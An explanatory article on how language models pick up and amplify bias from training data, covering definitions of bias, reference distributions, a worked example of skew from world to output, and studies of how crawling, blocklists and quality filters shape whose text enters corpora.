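# How language models inherit and amplify bias from their training data

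## What "bias" means and how its kinds are told apart

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It learns most of what it can do with language from text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Some groups wrote far more of that text than others, and writers describe members of different groups in different ways. Models reproduce these patterns and sometimes amplify them. Researchers use the word "bias" for all of these different things, but a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

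### How a language model is made

Developers begin by collecting text. The history of the Olmo 3 models is unusually easy to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team drew on these, along with academic documents, computer code and some smaller sources, to assemble the training corpus, which is the text the model learns from. The corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), of which 76% came from web pages and 0.04% from Wikipedia.

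Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of one exercise repeated over the whole corpus. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises the loss

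L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where θ stands for the parameters, x_t for the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions in the corpus.

The training objective penalises a model both for correcting a skew in the corpus and for exaggerating it. Suppose that after a certain phrase about an engineer the corpus continues with "she" 22 times in 100 and with "he" the other 78. If the model gives "she" the probability q, its average loss is −0.22 log q − 0.78 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.22. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.53, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.67 for a model that exaggerates the skew by giving "she" 6%. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, remark that such an objective describes the world as it is, not as people might wish it to be. Strictly, it represents the corpus, which may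 already differ from the world. Real models also miss the minimum, because their capacity is finite and most contexts occur only once.

A model that has finished pretraining, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. In post-training, Olmo 3 learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that passed a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 150 billion tokens for the intermediate stages of the smaller Olmo 3 model and 45 billion for the post-training of the whole family. The post-training figure is less than 1% of the pretraining text, but the amount of text alone does not show how much influence post-training has.

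To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Users or developers can adjust the probabilities before each draw with a setting called temperature (T). The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the program squares every probability before rescaling, so likely tokens become even more likely, and as T approaches zero it always picks the most likely token. How often tokens appear in the output can therefore differ a good deal from the model's probabilities, even when nobody has changed the model.

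### Statistical bias and social bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between what a procedure produces and some reference value. For a language model, both sides of the comparison are usually distributions. A researcher might compare the share of women among the engineers in a model's stories with a reference distribution, such as the share in the corpus, the share in labour statistics, or an even split. A systematic gap is one that isn't due to chance. If a model makes an engineer female with probability 20%, then 95% of batches of 100 stories will contain roughly 12 to 28 female engineers, so a researcher can conclude little from a single batch with 13.

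*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a purely statistical bias, which distorts test scores but doesn't wrong any group of people. The researchers gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which A, B, C and D were each the correct answer 250 times, so the reference distribution is an even split. Llama-30B, an early open model from Meta, chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. On the full examination, moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

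*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural differences in power, and calls it subjective and normative. The paper divides the resulting harms into representational ones, such as stereotypes, slurs and the omission of a group, and allocational ones, in which people lose resources or opportunities. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used a stricter definition in their 1996 work on bias in computer systems, which required a system to discriminate both systematically and unfairly. A random fault that denies one applicant a loan is not bias under that definition, and neither is a consistent error with no unfair result.

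A system can also be socially biased while matching the facts. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, discuss image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Search results showing 5% women would have matched that figure but might still have reinforced the idea that executives are men. Google changed its results to show more women. Suresh and Guttag argue that the people affected should have a say in such choices, since accurate data cannot settle them.

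Not every statistical bias is a defect. Hovy and Prabhumoye compare bias to the prior in Bayesian statistics, which is what someone expects before seeing evidence. In their view, a prior causes trouble when someone keeps it despite contrary evidence or applies it where it does not belong. A model that assigns a high probability to a Finnish sentence continuing in Finnish has a strong and useful bias in this sense.

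### The reference distribution

A claim that a model is biased, or no longer biased, is incomplete unless it names the standard of comparison. Suppose that 6% of the engineers in a model's stories are women. That is 44 percentage points below an even split, 24 points below the labour market if women are 30% of working engineers, and 16 points below the training corpus if they are 22% of the engineers there. If the developers adjust the model until its stories reach 30%, the stories will match the labour market, but they will exceed the corpus by 8 points and still fall 20 points short of parity.

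In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) define a model as biased when its predictions diverge from an ideal distribution that the researcher specifies for a particular application. They took the idea from research on standardised testing, where one author wrote in 1981 that a test "cannot be called biased without reference to a specific prediction situation". They concede that people may not agree on an ideal, and suggest that researchers could then name a direction, such as more equal use of pronouns for computer scientists, without fixing an exact target.

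Published tests contain such choices even when nobody states them. *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Talat and Blodgett, 2025) lists the ideal result for several well-known tests. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, with one more stereotyped than the other, and counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped one. The ideal is 50%. The Equity Evaluation Corpus changes the gender or race of a person in a sentence, and the ideal is an equal sentiment score for both versions. All the listed tests use some form of parity as their reference. None compares a model with its training corpus, so a bad score on any of them is evidence of bias but not of amplification.

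Researchers often don't state their choice. *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 survey by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues of 146 papers on bias in language processing, found that the papers' ideas of bias were vague and inconsistent, and that the papers often didn't explain who is harmed or why. In 2024, Gallegos and colleagues similarly wrote that many methods rely on an implicit standard, such as that an output should not depend on the social group in the input, without stating the values that would justify it. Talat and Blodgett go further and call bias an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that it has several senses, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. They may well be right about social bias, but a researcher can still measure a gap exactly if both distributions are specified.

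### From the world to the output

A skew can enter at several points between the world and a model's output. The invented figures below show where, by tracking the share of women among engineers through five stages. In this example, every mention of an engineer makes the person's gender clear.

| Stage | Women among engineers (invented) | What changed the share at this step | Name of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
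| The world | 30% | | |
| Web text | 25% | Writers mention women engineers less often than their numbers would suggest | Representation bias |
| Training corpus | 22% | Collection and filtering drop more of the text written by and about them | Selection bias |
| Model probabilities | 20% | The learning method underweights the rarer pattern | Inductive bias |
| Outputs | 6% | The program samples at a temperature of 0.5 | Bias amplification |

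Representation bias is a skew in how often groups appear in text or in what writers say about them. The drop from 30% to 25% is a skew in how often a group appears. A web page on which every woman engineer is somebody's assistant would skew what is said about women without changing the count. Selection bias is a skew caused by whose texts enter the corpus. It can begin before any developer acts, because people who publish nothing online leave no text to collect.

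At the next step, the corpus is fixed and the result depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning the preferences that decide how it generalises beyond its data. In the example, those preferences lower women's share of engineers by 2 percentage points. The model's probabilities then put the odds of a woman at 1 to 4. In the last step, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 1 to 16, a share of just under 6%.

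Bias amplification occurs when a skew in the outputs is larger than the corresponding skew in the training corpus. In the table, it is the drop from 22% in the third row to 6% in the fifth. It does not include any difference between the world and the corpus. If 22% of the engineers in a model's stories were women, the model would have inherited the whole skew of its corpus without amplifying it.

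For an assistant, the table would need another row between the base model and the outputs, because post-training changes the model's probabilities. A researcher also needs access to the corpus and the probabilities to fill in every row, and the makers of commercial models seldom give it. If barriers to women's education or hiring explain part of the 30% in the first row, a model that reproduced that figure accurately would carry the effect of those barriers forward, even though no step in the chain had introduced an error.

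### The main classifications

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases into three groups. Preexisting bias comes from society and predates the system, technical bias comes from the technology's limits and design, and emergent bias appears in use, for instance when users differ from those the designers expected. In the chain above, preexisting bias covers the world and the web text, while technical bias covers everything from filtering to sampling. For language models, technical bias is too broad a category to be of much use because it includes the choice of corpus, the learning method and the temperature, which need different remedies.

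Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, divide the process more finely. Their scheme has seven sources of harm, one more than their version of 2019:

- Historical bias is present when the world itself, measured and sampled perfectly, leads a model to harmful results.
- Representation bias arises when the sample contains too little of some part of the population. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it recognised bridegrooms less well in pictures from India and Pakistan.
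- Measurement bias comes from a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, such as arrests for crimes where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.
- Aggregation bias follows from one model for groups that need different treatment. General tools for analysing tweets misread posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which aggressive-sounding phrases were sometimes a local rapper's lyrics.
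- Learning bias, the addition of 2021, occurs when modelling choices widen differences in performance. Shrinking a model to save memory, for example, tends to preserve the commonest features and lose rare ones.
- Evaluation bias lies in unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so poor performance on them barely affected the scores.
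- Deployment bias appears when people use a system for something other than its purpose, as when courts used predictions of future crime to help set the length of sentences.

Shah and colleagues distinguish four origins of bias in language processing and write them as formulas. In these, A is a human attribute such as age or gender, Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. P is the ideal distribution and Q is the observed one. The subscript s marks the source data, on which the model trains, and t marks the target population, to which people apply the model. The sign ≁ means "differs from".

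Selection bias occurs when the people behind the training data differ from the people the model will serve, written Q(A_s) ≁ P(A_t). For decades, programs that label nouns and verbs were trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, and they worked best on the language of middle-aged white men, who had written most of those articles. Label bias occurs when the answers attached to the data are skewed for some group, written Q(Y_s | A_s) ≁ P(Y_s | A_s). For example, people who rate posts for hate speech make more mistakes on posts by Black users when they do not know the norms of those users' speech.

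Shah and colleagues give no separate inequality for semantic bias, which they locate in the parameters of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. These may place "doctor" closer to "he" than to "she". The fourth origin, overamplification, is Q(Ŷ_s | A_s) ≁ Q(Y_s | A_s) ∼ P(Y_t | A_t), meaning that the predictions differ from the data even though the data match the ideal. In one collection of images, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention women, and standard models trained on it predict women 63% of the time. Read literally, the formula excludes cases where a model amplifies a skew that was already objectionable. Bias amplification as it appears in the chain includes those cases, so its definition needs only the first half of the formula, the difference between predictions and data.

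Hovy and Prabhumoye keep these four origins, which they call data, annotation, input representations and models, and add a fifth, research design. Their main example of bias from research design is the dominance of English. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages, about two-thirds of which had no collection of grammatically analysed sentences. Researchers work on languages with plentiful data and produce more data for them. Research design affects which corpora and models exist at all, so it falls outside the chain.

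These schemes date from a period when most systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, and they fit language models imperfectly. In pretraining, the "label" is the next token, so a sentence that calls an engineer "he" is both input and answer. The distinction between label bias and semantic bias largely disappears, and both become part of how text portrays people. Human judgement still enters elsewhere, as when Ettinger and colleagues scored web pages with a quality classifier trained on chosen collections of good and ordinary text. "Quality" there is a proxy of the kind that Suresh and Guttag discuss under measurement bias.

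### Outcome disparity and error disparity

Shah and colleagues also separate the origins of bias from its effects, which they divide into outcome disparity and error disparity. An outcome disparity exists when the distribution of predictions for a group differs from the ideal distribution, Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A). An error disparity exists when the model makes more frequent or larger errors for one group than for another. With the error written as ε = |Y − Ŷ|, the condition is Q(ε | A_i) ≁ Q(ε | A_j) for two values of the attribute. The ideal for errors is always equality between groups, so much of the argument about ideals does not apply to error disparity.

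Outcome disparities and error-rate disparities can each occur without the other. Suppose a hypothetical program screens two groups of 100 job applicants, each with 50 qualified people. If it approves all 50 qualified people in the first group, but 25 qualified and 25 unqualified people in the second, both groups have a 50% approval rate, so there is no outcome disparity. The error rate, however, is zero for the first group and 50% for the second. If the program instead makes ten mistakes in each group, all wrongful approvals in the first and all wrongful rejections in the second, the error rates are equal but the approval rates are 60% and 40%.

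For language models, an outcome disparity typically concerns the people a text is about, as with the missing women engineers, while an error disparity means the system works less well for some groups. For example, Gallegos and colleagues cite a finding that language-identification software more often fails to recognise African American English as English. The five-stage chain describes a group's share, so it captures outcome disparities well but hardly covers error disparities. A model whose stories represent every group in the right proportion may still give worse answers to speakers of an under-represented dialect.

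### One word, several meanings

Authors use the same names for different things, and two of the most common terms are among the least consistently used. Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, define data selection bias by the choice of texts, including their subject, genre, date and authors. Zheng and colleagues use "selection bias" for the preference for certain answer letters described above, which is unrelated to data selection. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), keeps that usage. It notes that the earlier work examined only the probability of an answer's first token, and finds that the written answers of instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained on instructions, are more robust.

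"Representation bias" has a similar problem. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, follows Suresh and Guttag in using the term for data that fail to cover the diversity of a population. A reader who assumes that meaning in a study of stereotypes will misread the study.

| Term | Meaning in the chain above | Other meanings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Whose texts enter the corpus | Any skew from the choice of texts, including topic and date (Navigli and colleagues); any difference between the training distribution and the true one (Suresh and Guttag); a preference for certain answer letters (Zheng and colleagues) |
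| Representation bias | How often groups appear in text and what writers say of them | Too few examples of some group for the model to work well on it (Suresh and Guttag, *ECHO*) |
| Amplification | Outputs more skewed than the corpus | Widening of differences in performance, under the name of learning bias (Suresh and Guttag) |
| Bias, unqualified | A gap from a stated reference distribution | A prior expectation (Hovy and Prabhumoye); unequal treatment rooted in power (Gallegos and colleagues) |

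### The intervention test

For practical purposes, two biases are distinct if an intervention can remove one and leave the other. Their names alone don't show whether they are the same.

Suresh and Guttag begin their article with two cases of bias that respond differently to the same fix. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague trains a model on résumés and the ratings people gave them, and finds that it seldom recommends women. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the ratings themselves were skewed and the added ratings repeated the skew. Adding data made up for a shortage of examples but didn't correct a flawed measure, which is good reason to treat representation bias and measurement bias, as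 Suresh and Guttag use the terms, as separate problems.

An earlier version of the same paper gives a purely statistical example, in which a group makes up 5% of a population. A perfectly random sample of that population has no selection bias in the statistician's sense, but a model trained on it may still work less well for the group because it has few examples to learn from.

Zheng and colleagues applied the test in an experiment on whether language models favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. In an ordinary multiple-choice exam, the two coincide. For each letter, the researchers computed how often the model was right when that letter was correct, and they measured the bias as the standard deviation across letters. For GPT-3.5-turbo on a broad exam, the bias was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option and A the third, left it at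 5.1. Removing the letters reduced it to 1.0, so that model's preference was mostly for the letter. Llama-30B still showed a pronounced preference without the letters, so position mattered there as well. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the experimental design is still sound.

The test separates the steps in the example of the invented engineers. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1 increases the share of women in the outputs from 6% to 20% without changing the corpus or the model. Better filtering changes the corpus. Suppose it raises the share of women there from 22% to 25%, and the learning method reduces the odds by the same factor as before. The share in the outputs at a temperature of 0.5 then rises only from 6% to 8%. Even a corpus that matched the world at 30% would yield outputs of about 13%. A developer who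 repaired the data and then looked only at the outputs might conclude that the repair had failed.

One weakness of the test is that an intervention can offset a bias without removing it. Suresh and Guttag note that a developer may counter historical bias by deliberately sampling some groups more heavily, which makes the data look better without changing the world. Post-training that teaches a model to mention women engineers could likewise bring the outputs to 30% while the corpus stayed at 22%. The test therefore has to examine the step where the bias arises as well as the end of the chain. Shah and colleagues similarly criticize research on debiasing, which they think has focused on symptoms and neglected origins.

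An intervention aimed at one bias can also reduce another. Suresh and Guttag observe that learning bias does the most damage to groups with few examples, so collecting more examples can reduce learning bias as well as underrepresentation in the data. The two still count as separate biases because the test requires only that some intervention can change one without the other, as using a different learning method on the same data would.

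### Are there five parallel mechanisms?

The intervention test only partly supports treating selection bias, representation bias, inductive bias, bias amplification and confirmation bias as five mechanisms of the same kind, each adding its share of distortion.

Selection bias and representation bias are distinct because a developer could change either one without changing the other much. Suppose the developer added a large body of text by women engineers who, like other writers, mostly describe male colleagues. That would change whose text is in the corpus but leave its portrayal of engineers mostly the same. Swapping the pronouns in half of the existing sentences, a known technique for balancing data, would change the portrayal while keeping every author. Selection still affects representation, however. Navigli and colleagues describe selection as a bias that sets off others in a cascade,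 because each document brings its own portrayal of people into the corpus.

Inductive bias is a learning method's preference for some rules over others that fit the same data, and it need not involve a gap from any reference distribution. Every finite corpus is compatible with many rules for continuing a new sentence, and a method with no preference among them could not predict anything it had not already seen. A developer can therefore replace one inductive bias with another but cannot eliminate inductive bias altogether. Whether a preference also produces a social bias depends on the corpus. For example, a tendency to underweight rare patterns does not harm women engineers if they are common in the corpus.

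Bias amplification is a measured result in which a model's outputs are more skewed than its training corpus, whatever the cause. In the invented example it has two causes, the learning method (from 22% to 20%) and the temperature (from 20% to 6%), and a developer can remove either one without removing the other. An intervention can change amplification only by acting on a cause like these. Listing amplification alongside inductive bias therefore counts the same thing twice, as an effect and as a cause of that effect.

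Navigli and colleagues argue that most types of bias originate in corpora, while Hovy and Prabhumoye hold that overamplification comes from the models themselves, and name the training objective as one source. These claims conflict only if amplification counts as another type of bias. If it is instead a comparison between corpus and output, both can be true, since most skews could begin in the corpus and the model could then enlarge them.

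Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, weighing or producing evidence in favour of a belief already held, can occur at more than one point in the chain. The people who wrote the web text may have had it, and a model may show something like it when a user states an opinion and then asks for evidence. Readers may have it too. Suresh and Guttag mention it under deployment bias, as a reason a system that performs well in isolation can do harm once people interpret its results. The model and its readers would need separate interventions, so by the intervention test the name covers more than one bias.

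## Selection bias: whose text is collected and kept

Selection bias is a mismatch between the people whose text a model learns from and the people it will serve, so the same corpus can be biased for one use and not for another. A model trained only on the writing of British lawyers has no selection bias if only British lawyers will use it, but it has a lot if it will tutor children in Lagos. Shah and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance which human attributes will matter. Researchers often check age and gender, but an attribute that seems unimportant today, such as handedness, could turn out to matter.

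Word-labelling programs trained on the *Wall Street Journal* are the standard example of selection bias. In theory, they make more errors the more a writer differs from the average *Journal* author of the 1980s and 1990s. Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard first documented the problem in 2015, and Shah and colleagues call it the "Wall Street Journal effect". The choice of newspaper unintentionally determined the age, race and sex of the writers in the training data.

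Web corpora draw on far more people than one newspaper does, but they still leave out much of what people write online. Suppose a nurse in Manila writes a blog, mostly in English with an occasional paragraph in Tagalog. Before a model can learn from the blog, a crawler has to find it, the site has to permit crawling, and a series of automatic filters has to keep it.

### Who writes and what a crawler reaches

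*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that the sources developers treat as examples of good writing come from a fairly narrow set of people. Women and rural people are under-represented among Wikipedia's editors. Of the ten people whom the English edition mentions most often, seven are US presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an early language model, from pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to and upvoted. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In a public replica of that corpus, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were British and American news sites.

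Common Crawl, the archive from which most open corpora start, is broader but still uneven. Its own counts for 2024 and 2025 put English at between 40% and 50% of pages, and every other language below 10%. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a widely used English corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages sampled. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and the Philippines 0.1% as many. Hosting location is a poor guide to where authors live, since a blog written elsewhere may well sit on an American server, but hosting alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

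It is still hard to establish where most web text was written. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora derived from Common Crawl, using only the web address, and succeeded for 25.6%. Among the labels with the highest confidence, 41% matched the region the page declared and 22% matched the server's location. Al Ghussin and colleagues offer the labels as weak evidence for audits and warn against treating them as the location of authors.

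Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out of all or part of a site, and Common Crawl's crawler complies. Since 2023, many news publishers have used this file to shut out AI companies. Such refusals probably remove professional writing more than amateur writing, while most quality filters do the reverse. Unlike filtering, they are also the owner's choice. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AboutMe* that some people would rather keep their work out of training data, so exclusion does not always harm the author.

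### From a crawl to a corpus

Developers filter crawled web text before training on it because much of it is repeated boilerplate, program code, pornography or abuse. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a corpus built from FineWeb, also lists the steps used to build FineWeb itself. The FineWeb pipeline first extracts the text of each page and drops pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of adult sites. It keeps documents that a language classifier scores at 0.65 or more for English, and discards repetitive documents and those that fail other simple checks. It then removes near-duplicates within each crawl snapshot and applies most of the filtering rules from C4, leaving about 15 trillion tokens. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only documents that another classifier rates as educational, which leaves 1.3 trillion tokens at a cut-off score of 3.

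Small disadvantages compound over successive collection and filtering steps. If a small group's pages survive each of five steps at 90% of the rate for other pages, the group's share of the corpus falls to about 59% of its original level. An audit of any single step would show only a modest difference.

Blocking whole sites is a crude way to filter out adult material. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses from a collection that schools normally use to control internet access. The list includes several social networks and other sites where users post their own material, because some of that material is adult. A developer who filters with the list will also lose ordinary posts on those sites.

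Language identification could also exclude the blog from Manila. To see whose pages filters remove, Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about me" or "about us" page from Common Crawl snapshots of 2020 to 2023. They extracted what the owners said about their interests, occupations and locations, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Pages from Asia scored lowest on all four language filters even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages did mix languages. On others, the filters mistook English text full of local names or products for another language.

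For other languages, the problem is often a filtering rule designed for English. For example, no single limit on average word length suits every language. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares ways of setting such limits separately for each language. It leaves out settings under which a single filter would have removed more than 75% of the data in at least one language.

Deduplication and mixing get less scrutiny than the filters, but both change whose text counts. Deduplication stops a press release that appears on a thousand sites from counting a thousand times. Mixing sets how much of each source goes into training. *SmolLM2* (2025), for instance, used 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, another filtered web corpus, because that blend did well on benchmarks. *Apertus* (2025) describes its English web sources, which include FineWeb-Edu and an educational subset of DCLM, as partly overlapping subsets of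 Common Crawl. A developer who combines them does not get independent samples of the web, and a page that Common Crawl missed will be absent from all of them.

### Word blocklists

The makers of C4 removed every document that contained even one word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that lacked only this step and found that the filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents.

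The researchers used a classifier trained on tweets and census data to assign each document to its most likely variety of English. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. The researchers also sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. In that small sample, most of the removed documents were the kind the list was meant to remove, but a sizeable minority were pages on subjects such as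 same-sex marriage.

The dialect figures need more caution, because the classifier performs badly on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out from C4. Even where the classifier was at least 90% certain, the judges found features of the dialect in only 23% of texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. However, a separate program that looks for grammatical constructions, such as "he at home" for "he is at home", found all of them less often after the blocklist had been applied. The blocklist clearly removed a disproportionate amount of writing in the dialect, but 42% is a poor estimate of how much.

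### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores a page by how closely it resembles text that someone has chosen as good. OpenAI's influential filter for GPT-3 (2020) was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from a random sample of Common Crawl, and pages resembling the first group were more likely to be kept. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers, which they could match to local census data by ZIP code.

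Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small. With other factors held constant, schools in areas with double the home values scored about one percentage point higher on average. But these advantages tend to occur together. Based on the published coefficients, a school would score about 9 percentage points higher if it had four times as many students, its county were 50 percentage points more urban, and its area had four times the home values and 40 percentage points more graduates. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

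Topic made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which would put most personal blogs at a disadvantage. The scores also had little relation to other ideas of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

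Lucy and colleagues included a version of the same filter in their audit. When they discarded the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, the filter removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. When they kept only the top 10%, it retained 38% of pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. Contrary to another of their expectations, a country's wealth did not predict how its pages scored. The two audits suggest that quality filters mostly select for topic and style, and that social groups gain or lose according to what they write about and how.

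Current corpora use different reference texts. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on a language model's ratings of how educational pages are. According to *SmolLM2*, the DCLM classifier was trained on example answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. Style still affects these classifiers' scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rephrasing 100,000 documents in the style of Wikipedia raised their average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49, and their average scores on two rival classifiers from about 1.2 to 1.6. It also found that score cut-offs of 3 or 4 over-represent certain subjects.

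Deas and colleagues compared how much African American English remains in a dozen open corpora. The table gives six of their counts. All six come from the same unreliable classifier, so they are better for comparing corpora than for measuring any one of them.

| Corpus | Main filtering | Documents classed as African American English |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Relatively little | 0.18% (± 0.09 points) |
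| C4 without the blocklist | Simple rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Simple rules and the blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Site blocklist and simple rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM | Quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The corpora draw on different crawls, so filtering may not explain every difference. However, FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, and its share of African American English is about thirty times smaller. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters directly, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference text, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is. Pages about musicians may be part of the reason. The dialect classifier often labels them as African American English, and a Wikipedia-based filter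 gave music pages high scores in the audit by Lucy and colleagues.

### What filtering gains

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons for filtering, which are that the open web is noisy, repetitive and often toxic, and contains personal information. Some filters also reduce social bias. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist, despite its faults, lowered the proportion of African American English texts that their judges considered stereotyping or unsuitable for a model to produce. The judges still considered 24.5% of the remaining texts stereotyping and 28.9% unsuitable, but these figures are rough because they barely agreed with one another on either question. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) cites two earlier projects in which removing toxic text before training reduced measured bias.

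Quality classifiers are popular, but the evidence that they improve performance is mixed. In *SmolLM2*, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school-style examinations, while models trained on DCLM did better on common-sense questions. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that an educational classifier for Arabic raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 34.03% to 34.70%. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a model with 240 million parameters scored 5.0 percentage points higher on tests of logical inference when trained on FineWeb-Edu instead of RefinedWeb, a less selective corpus. A model with a billion parameters scored 4.4 points lower after the same change. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't establish what happens at full scale, but the reversal shows that developers cannot safely choose a filter based on small trial models.

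These comparisons also miss some of the harm from filtering. Deas and colleagues note that the benchmarks used to guide data selection are unlikely to contain African American English. A filter that removed all text in the dialect could therefore improve a model's scores while making the model worse for people who speak it.

I think these findings support filtering in general but not the specific filters in use. Dodge and colleagues advise against word blocklists altogether, because the same word can be a slur from one speaker and friendly from another, and hateful text may contain none of the listed words.

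### A correlation that selection creates

Selection can also create a pattern that doesn't exist in the population. If two unrelated traits both affect whether a person's writing enters a corpus, the traits can become correlated inside it. Statisticians call inclusion in the corpus a collider, because the arrows from both traits meet there in a causal diagram.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women were born in both 1820 and 1980, and a corpus covers only people with an encyclopedia biography.

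| Year of birth | Men born | Women born | Men with a biography | Women with a biography | Women's share of births | Women's share of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 1980 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 33% |

In the population, year of birth is uncorrelated with gender, but among the biographies, someone born in 1980 is far more likely to be a woman than someone born in 1820. This correlation arises because the inequality between men and women changed over time. If women had been half as likely as men to get a biography in both periods, the first row would contain 10 women, and their share would be 33% in both rows.

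McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, gives the example of guessing the gender of a random person born in 1801. You might toss a coin, but you would guess differently if you knew the person had a Wikipedia page. People know both the world and Wikipedia, and can tell which one a question is about. A model that has learned only from selected text has no unselected population to compare that text with.

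*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) looked for the effect by giving two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager". Nothing in these sentences indicates gender, but the probability of a female pronoun rose with the year, with a correlation of 0.83 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa. It also tended to rise when the sentence named a country with greater gender equality.

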